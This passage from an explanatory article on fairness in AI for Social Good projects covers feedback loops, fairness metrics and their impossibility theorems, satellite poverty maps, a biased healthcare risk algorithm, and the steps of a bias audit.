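| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain results in terms the recipient can use, and make the system's purpose known by default | Staff at homeless shelters found a diagram of young people's friendships a confusing explanation | Explicability |
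| Privacy protection and consent | Respect the level of consent that applies to personal data | A hospital hand-washing monitor used depth images, which don't identify staff | Nonmaleficence, autonomy |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant group variables unless inclusion, safety or another ethical reason requires them | A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who were expecting a baby and ignored women | Justice |
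| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people free to decide what things mean to them | Automatic reminders take over a carer's nagging, leaving more time for companionship | Autonomy |

The researchers call all seven factors essential and equally important. They use "essential" in a rather weak sense, since a team must consider every factor but may leave one out for a clear and morally defensible reason. Considering all seven doesn't guarantee a good result either. So even the best-known supporters of the first view treat fairness as a condition that a project can sometimes set aside.

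The 27 cases support the list less firmly than one might expect from so many. The researchers chose seven as the most representative, partly for how well they could corroborate the factors, so the cases illustrate the factors but can't really test them. Only one of the seven, the virtual teaching assistant, illustrates fairness, and its mistake was tactless but not very harmful. The more serious examples of unfairness in the article, such as predictive policing, come from the wider literature.

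### Situational fairness

This factor responds to concern about the feedback loop in the police patrol model, in which biased data lead to biased actions that produce more biased data. The same could happen when models are used to predict premature birth in the United States. Floridi and colleagues write that long-standing prejudice against African-American women who seek treatment contributes to a rate of maternal morbidity more than three times that of white women, though the official statistics they cite are for deaths. A good model could direct care to women whom doctors have neglected, but a model trained on data that reflect this neglect could perpetuate it.

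To illustrate the loop, suppose a hospital serves two groups of 1,000 pregnant women, and 100 women in each group have a condition that leads to early birth. Staff take the first group's complaints more seriously, so they record 80 cases in that group and only 50 in the second. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk at 8% for the first group and 5% for the second.

The next year there are 2,000 new patients and enough appointments to examine 1,300 of them. If the hospital examines the women with the highest predicted risk, it sees all 1,000 in the first group and 300 in the second. The true rate is still 10% in both groups, so it finds 100 cases in the first and 30 in the second. The new records appear to confirm the model, and the gap in cases found has grown from 80 versus 50 to 100 versus 30. If the hospital had instead divided appointments in proportion to predicted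 risk, 800 to 500, it would have found 80 and 50 cases again. The original bias would have persisted but not grown. How fast a bias grows therefore depends partly on how people use the predictions.

Floridi and colleagues' remedy is to remove from the data "variables and proxies that are irrelevant to an outcome", unless inclusion, safety or another ethical reason requires them. They warn against removing too much. A word processor should work identically for users of every ethnicity, but it should give blind users extra help. Software for children also has to take their age into account. Floridi and colleagues mention a mental-health chatbot, supposedly suitable for children, that failed to understand a child's report of sexual abuse.

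In the hospital, the rule could work well if the data contain no information about which group a woman belongs to. The model then gives everyone the same risk of 6.5%, and the hospital examines about 650 women from each group and finds about 65 cases in each. But if the two groups live in different districts and the data include postcodes, the model can reconstruct the old ranking from the postcodes. The hospital will again find 100 cases in one group and 30 in the other, and if it has deleted the group variable, it will have no easy way to notice the difference.

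COMPAS shows that this danger is real. Its formula uses 137 variables, none of which is race, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Its errors still differed by race. ProPublica could show this only because the sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race. Buolamwini and Gebru had to add skin types to their photographs before they could check for bias. SAHELI's designers can't do the same kind of check for caste.

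Leaving out a variable can also cause unfairness. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The same label overstated women's risk relative to men's, and a judge who didn't know this might detain a woman unnecessarily. Correcting this means taking sex into account. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

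The word "irrelevant" is also hard to apply. Group membership looks highly relevant in the hospital's records because it predicts who has a recorded case. To call it irrelevant, a team would need to know from another source that the condition is equally common in both groups. Often nobody knows that, and the lack of reliable information may be why the team wanted a model.

The exception for "other ethical imperatives" can cover all these cases, but then the rule itself gives little guidance. A more useful rule would separate the decision to use a group variable in the model's predictions from the decision to keep it for checking them. The team should usually keep the variable, with strict limits on access, even when the model should not use it.

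### Is fairness really at the core?

Fairness is on every list, but never as the single top priority. It is one of Floridi and colleagues' seven factors, one of Akula and Garibay's six components and one of the Royal Society workshop's three subjects.

Such lists are advice, and there is less evidence about what projects do in practice. The largest survey, by Shi and colleagues, can't show how many papers measured fairness because it did not cover the subject. A project could be included in the Oxford database even if its team had never compared results for different groups. SAHELI's designers did compare results, by education and income.

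It is therefore reasonable to call trust, fairness and bias "core" to the movement's ethical literature, but unproven that they are core to its projects. The second view, that fairness is itself the good, has a further difficulty. Making face recognition software equally accurate for everyone would reduce wrongful matches, but a police force could also use the improved software to watch a minority more effectively. Whether the correction helps people depends on who uses the software and for what, which is the starting point of the first view.

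### Official support in 2025 and 2026

The US government endorsed the first view in 2022, when the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of its five principles. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the last of which is that systems are fair and their harmful biases are managed.

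The Trump administration changed course in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This doesn't strictly require NIST to drop fairness, since a gap in error rates is a technical fault whatever one thinks of diversity programmes, but it makes the subject politically awkward. The instruction also affects more than fairness, because climate change and misinformation are both problems that AI for Social Good projects try to solve. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

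*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the administration also withdrew more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including one on AI bias in schools. Some American states have their own rules, but in August *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reported that civil rights advocates feared new federal policies would make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory systems.

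Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also allows them to process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, where they can't otherwise detect and correct a bias. This is similar to keeping a group variable to check for bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026, and allowing developers of other kinds of AI to use sensitive data for the same purpose.

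## What does it mean for a model to be fair, and can all the definitions hold at once?

A team that records people's group membership can compare how a model treats different groups, but it still has to choose what to compare. Researchers have proposed many *fairness metrics*, numbers such as the gap between two groups' error rates, and a model can look fair by one and unfair by another.

In an invented example, a city offers rent money to people likely to lose their homes within a year. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. Without help, 500 people in A and 200 in B will lose their homes. The city uses a model to identify them.

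### Counting hits and misses

A *true positive* is somebody the model flags who would indeed lose their home. A *false positive* is somebody it flags who would have kept it. A *false negative* is somebody it misses, and a *true negative* is somebody it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the numbers come out like this:

| | Would lose home | Would keep home |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) |
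| Group A, not flagged | 100 false negatives (FN) | 400 true negatives (TN) |
| Group B, flagged | 160 true positives | 40 false positives |
| Group B, not flagged | 40 false negatives | 760 true negatives |

Most fairness metrics use one or more of these four rates:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR), or *recall*, is the share of people in need whom the model finds: TP / (TP + FN). It is 0.8 in both groups.
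- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people in need whom it misses: FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − TPR. It is 0.2 in both groups.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people not in need whom it flags anyway: FP / (FP + TN). It is 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B.
- *Precision*, or *positive predictive value* (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP). It is 0.8 in both groups.

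The denominators are easy to mix up. The 40 mistaken flags in B are 5% of the 800 people there who would keep their homes, but 20% of the 200 people flagged. ProPublica judged COMPAS by error rates such as FPR, while Northpointe defended it by citing its precision.

### Six definitions

| Definition | Condition | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / group size is equal | Fails: 50% and 20% |
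| Equal opportunity | TPR is equal | Holds: 0.8 |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR are both equal | Fails: FPR is 0.20 and 0.05 |
| Predictive parity | PPV is equal | Holds: 0.8 |
| Calibration | The same risk score means the same risk in each group | Depends on the scores behind the flags |
| Individual fairness | Similar people have similar chances | Depends on who counts as similar |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, is the simplest definition because it ignores who needs help. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. It allows a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another. The city could flag 350 people in each group, using the model in A but drawing lots in B, where it would find only about 70 of the 200 people in need. Demographic parity also rules out perfect predictions,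 which would flag 500 people in A and 200 in B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for hiring or admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Hardt and colleagues proposed *equalised odds* and its weaker version, *equal opportunity*, as alternatives. Perfect predictions satisfy both. Equalised odds also gives the decision-maker a reason to improve the data. If the city has poor records on one group, it can't accept more mistakes for that group, so it must either collect better records or make worse decisions about everybody else.

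*Predictive parity* concerns the people above a cutoff, while *calibration* concerns the risk scores themselves. In Chouldechova's version, a score is calibrated if, for every value *s*,

P(loses home | score = *s*, group A) = P(loses home | score = *s*, group B).

A stricter version also requires the score to be correct, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% lose their homes. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, for instance if most of the flagged people in A have scores near 90% and most of those in B have scores near 60%. Predictive parity doesn't guarantee calibration either. If the housing model gave only a yes or a no, it would not be calibrated, because 20% of the unflagged people in A lose their homes, compared with 5% in B.

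*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express it as

D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*).

Here d(*x*, *y*) measures, from 0 to 1, how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. M(*x*) gives person *x*'s chances of each outcome, and D is the gap between the two people's chances. If two tenants differ by 0.1, their chances of getting rent money may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A strict cutoff breaks this rule because two nearly identical tenants can fall on opposite sides of it. The city would need something like a lottery for borderline cases.

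Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the similarity measure, d, is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Somebody would still have to decide, for example, whether a tenant with a large debt and a supportive family is "similar" to one with a small debt and no family.

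### Why the definitions conflict

The housing model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but not equalised odds. Even a better programmer could make it satisfy equalised odds only by making its predictions perfect or giving up one of the other two properties.

To see why, let *n* be the size of a group and *p* its *base rate*, the share of its members who would lose their homes. The number of true positives is then *n* × *p* × TPR. Since true positives make up a share PPV of all flags, the total number of flags is TP / PPV, and the number of false positives is TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the false positives by the *n* × (1 − *p*) people who would keep their homes gives

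FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

This is Chouldechova's identity, except that she writes TPR as 1 − FNR. For group A it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

The city could equalise the false positive rates by flagging more people in B. Raising B's FPR to 0.20 without changing its TPR would increase false positives from 40 to 160. The city would then flag 320 people in B, only half of them correctly, so B's PPV would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Alternatively, the city could lower A's FPR to 0.05 and keep its PPV at 0.8. By the identity, A's TPR would then fall to 0.2, so the city would find 100 of the 500 people in need instead of 400.

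Chouldechova used the identity to explain the COMPAS dispute, since the base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. She also found a large gap in error rates when she raised the cutoff for "high risk", which some critics had argued ProPublica set too low.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

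- Scores are calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes only a little algebra. Let *x* be the average score of people who would lose their homes and *y* the average score of those who would keep them. By the second and third conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

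*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, which means *y* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*).

For group A this becomes *y* = 1 − *x*, and for group B *y* = (1 − *x*) / 4. Both equations hold only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, so a model can meet all three conditions without predicting perfectly, though it won't necessarily do so. The easiest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing whom to help.

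The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a caseworker's judgement, so replacing the model with people wouldn't avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score very close to meeting all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A model flags a share *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR of each group. If both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the city flags 50% of A and 32% of B. The shares could match only if TPR equalled FPR, in which case a flag would give no information about a person's need. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reviews earlier proofs and reports that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

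### How bad is the conflict?

The size of the conflict depends on the base rates and the quality of the model. If 25% of group A would lose their homes instead of 50%, the same TPR and PPV would produce false positive rates of 6.7% and 5%, a gap few people would consider serious. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) summarises research from 2023 which found that allowing small violations can make it possible to approximately satisfy several criteria, and that this gets easier as models improve. This is consistent with the approximate theorem, which rules out tiny gaps in difficult cases but allows moderate ones.

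Another option is to apply one fairness criterion to the score and a different one to the decisions based on it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. The decisions will still lack predictive parity when base rates differ. If this approach requires a separate cutoff for each racial group, it may also be illegal in the United States.

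The same 2026 article drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face very different costs. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect rule can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. This might work for tax audits, where people can decide to pay what they owe, but tenants who can't afford the rent are much less able to change their behaviour.

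### Help, punishment and the fairness tree

Suppose a landlords' association obtains the city's predictions and turns away everyone the model flags. The same prediction errors then cause a different harm. Among people who would have kept up with the rent, those in A are now four times as likely as those in B to be refused a home. In the city's programme, these false positives received money they didn't strictly need, which wastes some of the budget but doesn't hurt them. The main concern there is the people the model misses.

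This distinction is central to the "fairness tree" of Aequitas, a free toolkit for checking models for bias. When Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) asked data scientists and policymakers to try the toolkit, both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which to use. The researchers and policymakers then designed the tree together, as a series of questions that lead to a metric. One question is whether the action that follows a prediction will help people or hurt them.

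Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, explain the choices in more detail. The main ones are:

| What a flag brings | Among whom should the groups be compared? | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | People who don't deserve it | FPR |
| Punishment | People who receive it | False discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − PPV |
| Help | People who need it | FNR |
| Help | People who don't receive it | False omission rate, FN / (FN + TN) |
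| Help, but only for a few | People who need it | TPR (recall) |

The tree doesn't settle everything. COMPAS falls under punishment when judges use it to detain people, but ProPublica's figures correspond to the first row and Northpointe's defence to the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive means jailing somebody who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score, because a doctor applies one threshold to all patients, so a given score needs to mean the same thing for each of them.

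A flag from the model that predicts police misconduct can help an officer by leading to counselling or extra training, but it can also harm the officer if the department holds it against them. Saleiro and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of error, mistaken flags and missed officers, across groups.

### When there are only a few places

The number of people a programme can serve also affects the choice of fairness measure. Saleiro and colleagues examined a model for a large American city that wanted to offer support to 150 people at high risk of reoffending, out of about 400,000. Because the programme was meant to help people, they focused on missed cases and chose the false omission rate. It was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, which they reported as a bias.

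But with so few places, this metric hardly depends on the model. About 4.4% of the 400,000 people, or 17,600, would reoffend within the period. The model chose 150 people, of whom about 110 (73%) would reoffend. Selecting them lowers the overall false omission rate only from 4.40% to about 4.37%. The racial gap therefore came almost entirely from different base rates, and no other choice of 150 people could have closed it.

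Rodolfa and colleagues make this point in general terms and recommend recall instead. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate, but the ratio between groups is more informative when recall is very low. If a programme reaches 1% of the people in need in one group and 0.5% in another, the false negative rates are 99% and 99.5%, which look nearly equal. Comparing recall shows that people in need in the first group are twice as likely to get help.

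Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) followed this reasoning in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*. They built models for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which could help about 100 tenants a month, so they compared TPR among the 100 tenants with the highest scores. Black people made up 14% of the county's population but 60% of the tenants who became homeless after an eviction filing, so the researchers wanted a higher TPR for Black tenants than for white ones. In their two best models, the ratios of Black to white TPR were 1.34 and 1.14. TPR was slightly lower for women than for men, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.87.

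The gap between people who became homeless again and those who became homeless for the first time was much larger than the gaps by race or sex. One of the two models found 55% of the first group but only 4% of the second. In one group of tenants the researchers examined, over 80% of those the county was already helping had never been homeless. Switching to the model could therefore take help away from people at risk of becoming homeless for the first time, and a team that compared only protected groups would not notice.

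Equal recall can also reduce the total number of people helped. In an invented example, a city has 100 places to give to two groups of 1,000, longtime residents and newcomers, with 100 people in need in each. The city has good records on longtime residents, so 80% of those it selects are in need. It knows almost nothing about the newcomers, so it selects them no better than chance, and only 10% of those it selects are in need. Giving every place to longtime residents would reach 80 people in need. Equal recall would require giving about 11 places to longtime residents and 89 to newcomers, which would reach about 9 people in need in each group, or 18 in total.

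Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that this kind of loss has no upper limit. They propose counting, for each group, only the people the city could have reached by giving that group all the places. In the example, that is 80 longtime residents and 10 newcomers. Giving each group 50 places would reach half of each number, helping 45 people in total. This is a reasonable compromise while the records are poor, though better records on newcomers would help more than either rule.

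All these metrics compare people by need, which is different from how much they would benefit, as the SAHELI team found when it stopped simply predicting who would drop out. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) used records from a regional homelessness system and measured each service by a household's chance of leaving homelessness with it. The "improvement" metric measures how much a household gains, and "regret" measures how far it falls short of the best available option. The existing allocation favoured households with children by one of these metrics and households without children by the other.

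### Unequal starting points

None of the group metrics reflects why 500 people in A would lose their homes and only 200 in B. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that this is a basic flaw. The usual metrics cover a single decision and leave out the conditions that lead to it and its consequences.

His main example is a version of COMPAS that makes no errors and so satisfies both equalised odds and predictive parity. But judges who followed it would jail a larger share of Black defendants because, Green argues, past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime. The courts would be punishing people for the effects of earlier injustice, even though the tool met both definitions of fairness.

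Hardt and colleagues had already proved part of this. Their fairness definitions, as well as demographic parity, use only a person's group, the prediction and the outcome. In one city, group A might be losing homes because landlords overcharge its members, and in another because a factory closed. The data on those three variables could be the same in both cities, so no metric of this type could distinguish them.

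Green recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces inequality before the decision, for example through better access to education and affordable housing. The other makes the decision less damaging, by jailing fewer people before trial or offering support to those at high risk. He calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, though the theorem still holds. The first reform moves the groups towards equal base rates, which is one of the theorem's exceptions, and the second makes the remaining conflict matter less.

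The objection is weaker when the people a model flags get help. A perfect model for the rent programme would direct money to 500 people in A and 200 in B, so accuracy alone would favour the group that is worse off. Green himself wants people rated high risk to get aid instead of jail. But rent money doesn't stop landlords from overcharging, and the city may have to pay again next year.

Rodolfa and colleagues offer a way to take unequal starting points into account within the metrics. If past injustice explains the difference in base rates, a programme can aim for recall in proportion to need:

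TPR(A) / TPR(B) = *p*(A) / *p*(B).

Suppose the city can reach 290 people in need and its help always works. Under equal recall, it would reach about 207 people in A and 83 in B. The share losing their homes would fall to 29.3% in A and 11.7% in B, so A's rate would still be two and a half times B's. Under the weighted rule, the city would reach 250 people in A and 40 in B, leaving rates of 25% and 16%. The gap would narrow, but somebody in B who is about to lose their home would have a 20% chance of help, compared with 50% in A. Rodolfa and colleagues say there is no theoretically right choice here and advise considering a range of options.

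There is also a philosophical reply. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity can all be special cases of equality of opportunity, the principle that irrelevant characteristics shouldn't determine how well a person's life goes. Philosophers disagree mainly about which characteristics those are. The metrics therefore have moral content, and choosing one means taking a side in that disagreement. This doesn't fully answer Green, because the city would still need evidence from outside the table to know whether discrimination made A's members poor.

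Other defenders of metrics argue that, because of the arithmetic, officials have to be explicit about trade-offs they might prefer to hide. Green replies that this applies only to trade-offs among the options already under consideration. For example, a court that compares ways of choosing whom to detain may never consider detaining fewer people. He still accepts the metrics where the differences between groups don't reflect social hierarchy and the decision won't make such a hierarchy worse.

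Rodolfa and colleagues agree that fair predictions are only a proxy for fair outcomes. A city could achieve equal recall in A and B and still prevent far more evictions in B if landlords in A took the rent money and evicted their tenants anyway.

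## How is bias found in a project meant to do good, and what can be done about it?

Fairness metrics compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. They can't show that the records are wrong, that some people are missing from them, or that the team is predicting the wrong thing. To find these faults, somebody has to review the whole project, from the choice of problem to how staff use the results.

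### The problem and the data

*Doing Data Science for Social Good, Responsibly* (Thomas, 2021) describes a project that used the records of 15 million mobile phone owners in Kenya to track seasonal workers travelling to a malarial area and back home. The researchers recommended closer malaria surveillance in the workers' home towns, but a journalist for *Nature* found that malaria officers had not used the analysis. Thomas contrasts the excitement about such methods with the lack of money for bed nets, insecticides, drugs and health workers. A fairness metric would not reveal this mistake, because the team made it before there was a model. Choosing a problem because phone records exist also tends to favour people who own phones.

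Gaps in the data can hide a problem. Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, draw on two years of projects at Microsoft's AI for Good laboratory. They mention an anti-poaching system that learns from the records of park rangers, who patrol a vast area on foot and can't cover all of it thoroughly each month. A model could easily classify places that rangers seldom visit as safe. In another of their examples, a model that recognises fish from underwater cameras may be highly accurate on a few common species but useless to researchers who need to know whether a very rare one is present.

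Labels can be unreliable too, especially when they depend on human judgement. For example, "depression" has a different meaning in conversation than in a clinic. Kshirsagar and colleagues recommend having several people label each example and measuring how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, though, because the labellers may share a misconception.

### Poverty seen from above

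Household surveys are expensive, so researchers train models to predict poverty from satellite images in places no survey has covered. Aid programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used the resulting maps to decide where to send help.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in ten countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the United States. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the surveyed regions, predicted the wealth of the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. They then simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of regions. The table gives the range across the ten countries. A rank correlation of 1 means the model ranked the regions exactly right from poorest to richest, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the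 true one.

| | Whole country | Urban regions only | Rural regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and surveyed wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest fifth that the programme found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

In every country, the model did substantially worse within cities, within the countryside, or both, than it did nationally. Cities are richer on average and easy to recognise from above, so a model can get a respectable national score largely by telling urban areas from rural ones. Outside India and the United States, the correlation between whether a region was urban and its wealth ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. An agency that relied on the national score to plan a programme for rural areas alone could find the model much less accurate there than it expected.

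Using the maps also led to errors in how aid was split between urban and rural areas, and the direction of the error varied by country. Predictions tend towards the average, which makes poor rural regions look richer than they are. As a result, rural areas in eight countries received 1 to 5 percentage points too little aid. In the Philippines and the United States, they received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth and urban life are less closely linked there, and the model seems to have missed poor people in built-up areas. A team that applied one country's correction to another might therefore make the error worse.

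### When spending stands in for sickness

The best-known case of a bad label comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and more appointments. Places are limited, so commercial algorithms are used to choose patients, and by industry estimates such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone whose risk score was in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

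The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it passed one common test of fairness, calibration, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar spending. At the median score, average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the hospital wanted to find people who were ill, and at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

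This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because the algorithm predicted spending, making it more accurate meant it reproduced these differences more closely.

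To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cutoff were equally ill in both groups. The Black share of the automatic list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual health in the year concerned, which a real model would have to predict. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers used the hospital's own data to train three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

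| Label | Black patients, as a share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Any of these labels might have seemed reasonable at the start, yet the last one nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

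Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. It isn't safe to rely on staff to notice and correct a model's bias, even when they have the patient's records.

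The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, and the manufacturer and the researchers hoped to use it to develop a better product.

Diagnoses are also an imperfect label, because patients can be ill without being diagnosed. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, a study of payments to American health insurers, warns that doctors may underdiagnose people from racial minorities, in which case its estimates of disparities are too low. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by looking at blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, which also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score,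 but these measurements exist only for patients who have been tested.

### Accurate until it moves

Teams usually test a model on a random part of the data kept out of training. This works badly when the examples come in clusters. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, take thousands of pictures of the same spot, so a model can learn that a certain clearing usually means deer. Kshirsagar and colleagues report that, until shortly before they wrote, all studies of species recognition had put pictures from the same cameras in both the training and the test data. They found precision and recall above 90%, but performance was much worse on cameras that were not in the training data, and worse still in a different ecosystem.

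They describe a similar fault in xBD, a large public collection of satellite images for assessing damage to buildings. It covers 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019, and its training and test sets both contain scenes from all 19. A relief agency needs a model that works on the next disaster, which will probably strike somewhere else. When researchers tried a trained damage model in a new location, its accuracy fell drastically, even within the same region. Another team found that a model could tell from a chest X-ray which hospital system had taken it. A pneumonia detector trained on those images might therefore have relied partly on which hospital system took the image, rather than on the patient's lungs.

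Kshirsagar and colleagues summarise other people's tests and don't give the size of each drop. But the tests consistently show a drop, which matters for fairness because the places with the least data are often the ones that most need help. The poverty-map figures come from random splits, which Aiken and colleagues chose because agencies tend to use such maps in countries that already have some survey data. The maps would probably do worse in a country with no surveys.

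### The steps of a bias audit

A *bias audit* is a planned check of a system's data, predictions and effects for differences between groups. Researchers have published several checklists, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use. The cases above suggest the following steps.

1. Write down what a prediction will lead to, whom each kind of mistake would hurt, and which metric follows from that. An audit that starts here can miss a badly chosen problem, because the team usually takes the project itself for granted.
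2. Compare the people or places in the data with those the project is supposed to serve. This can miss groups that the census or the charity's own records also leave out.
3. Compare the label with a separate measure of what matters, such as illness in the case of medical spending. Both measures may have the same bias, since people who can't see a doctor have neither bills nor diagnoses.
4. Test the model on places, periods or equipment that are new to it. The next disaster may still be unlike any in the test.
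5. Calculate the chosen metric for each group and for combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women. Small groups give unreliable figures, and unrecorded groups give none.
6. Find out who gets help once staff have acted on the predictions. This doesn't show whether the help works.
7. Repeat the audit when the model, the programme or the population changes. Harm can still go unnoticed in between.

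Free software can do most of the arithmetic in step 5. Aequitas, the toolkit with the "fairness tree", came out of the data science for social good work in Chicago. From a table of people's predictions, actual outcomes and groups, it calculates each group's error rates and divides them by those of a reference group. By default it accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, can calculate almost any measure of performance for each group and report the largest gap. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers the most metrics, with more than 70 for training data and predictions. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 also include methods for correcting a model. Google's What-If Tool is visual. A user can change one detail of a person's record and see how the prediction changes, find the most similar person who got a different result, or adjust each group's cutoff by hand.

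IBM handed AI Fairness 360 over to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and Fairlearn has become a community project. A charity should check a toolkit for recent updates before depending on it, because toolkits can remain free to download long after people stop maintaining them.

These tools can't check whether a label is the right one. If the hospital had used one to compare its risk scores with its spending records, it would have found almost no difference in calibration between Black and white patients.

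### Correcting a model

The most direct correction comes before training, when a team can collect missing data or choose a better label. If neither is possible, it can give some records more weight. In one common method, called *reweighing*, every combination of group and outcome gets the weight

(share of records from the group × share of records with the outcome) / share of records with both.

Suppose half the records are about women and 20% of all records have the outcome. If the two were unrelated, 10% of the records would be about women with the outcome. If only 5% are, each of those records gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. This weighting is sensible if the records miss half of women's cases, but if women have the outcome less often, the model learns something false.

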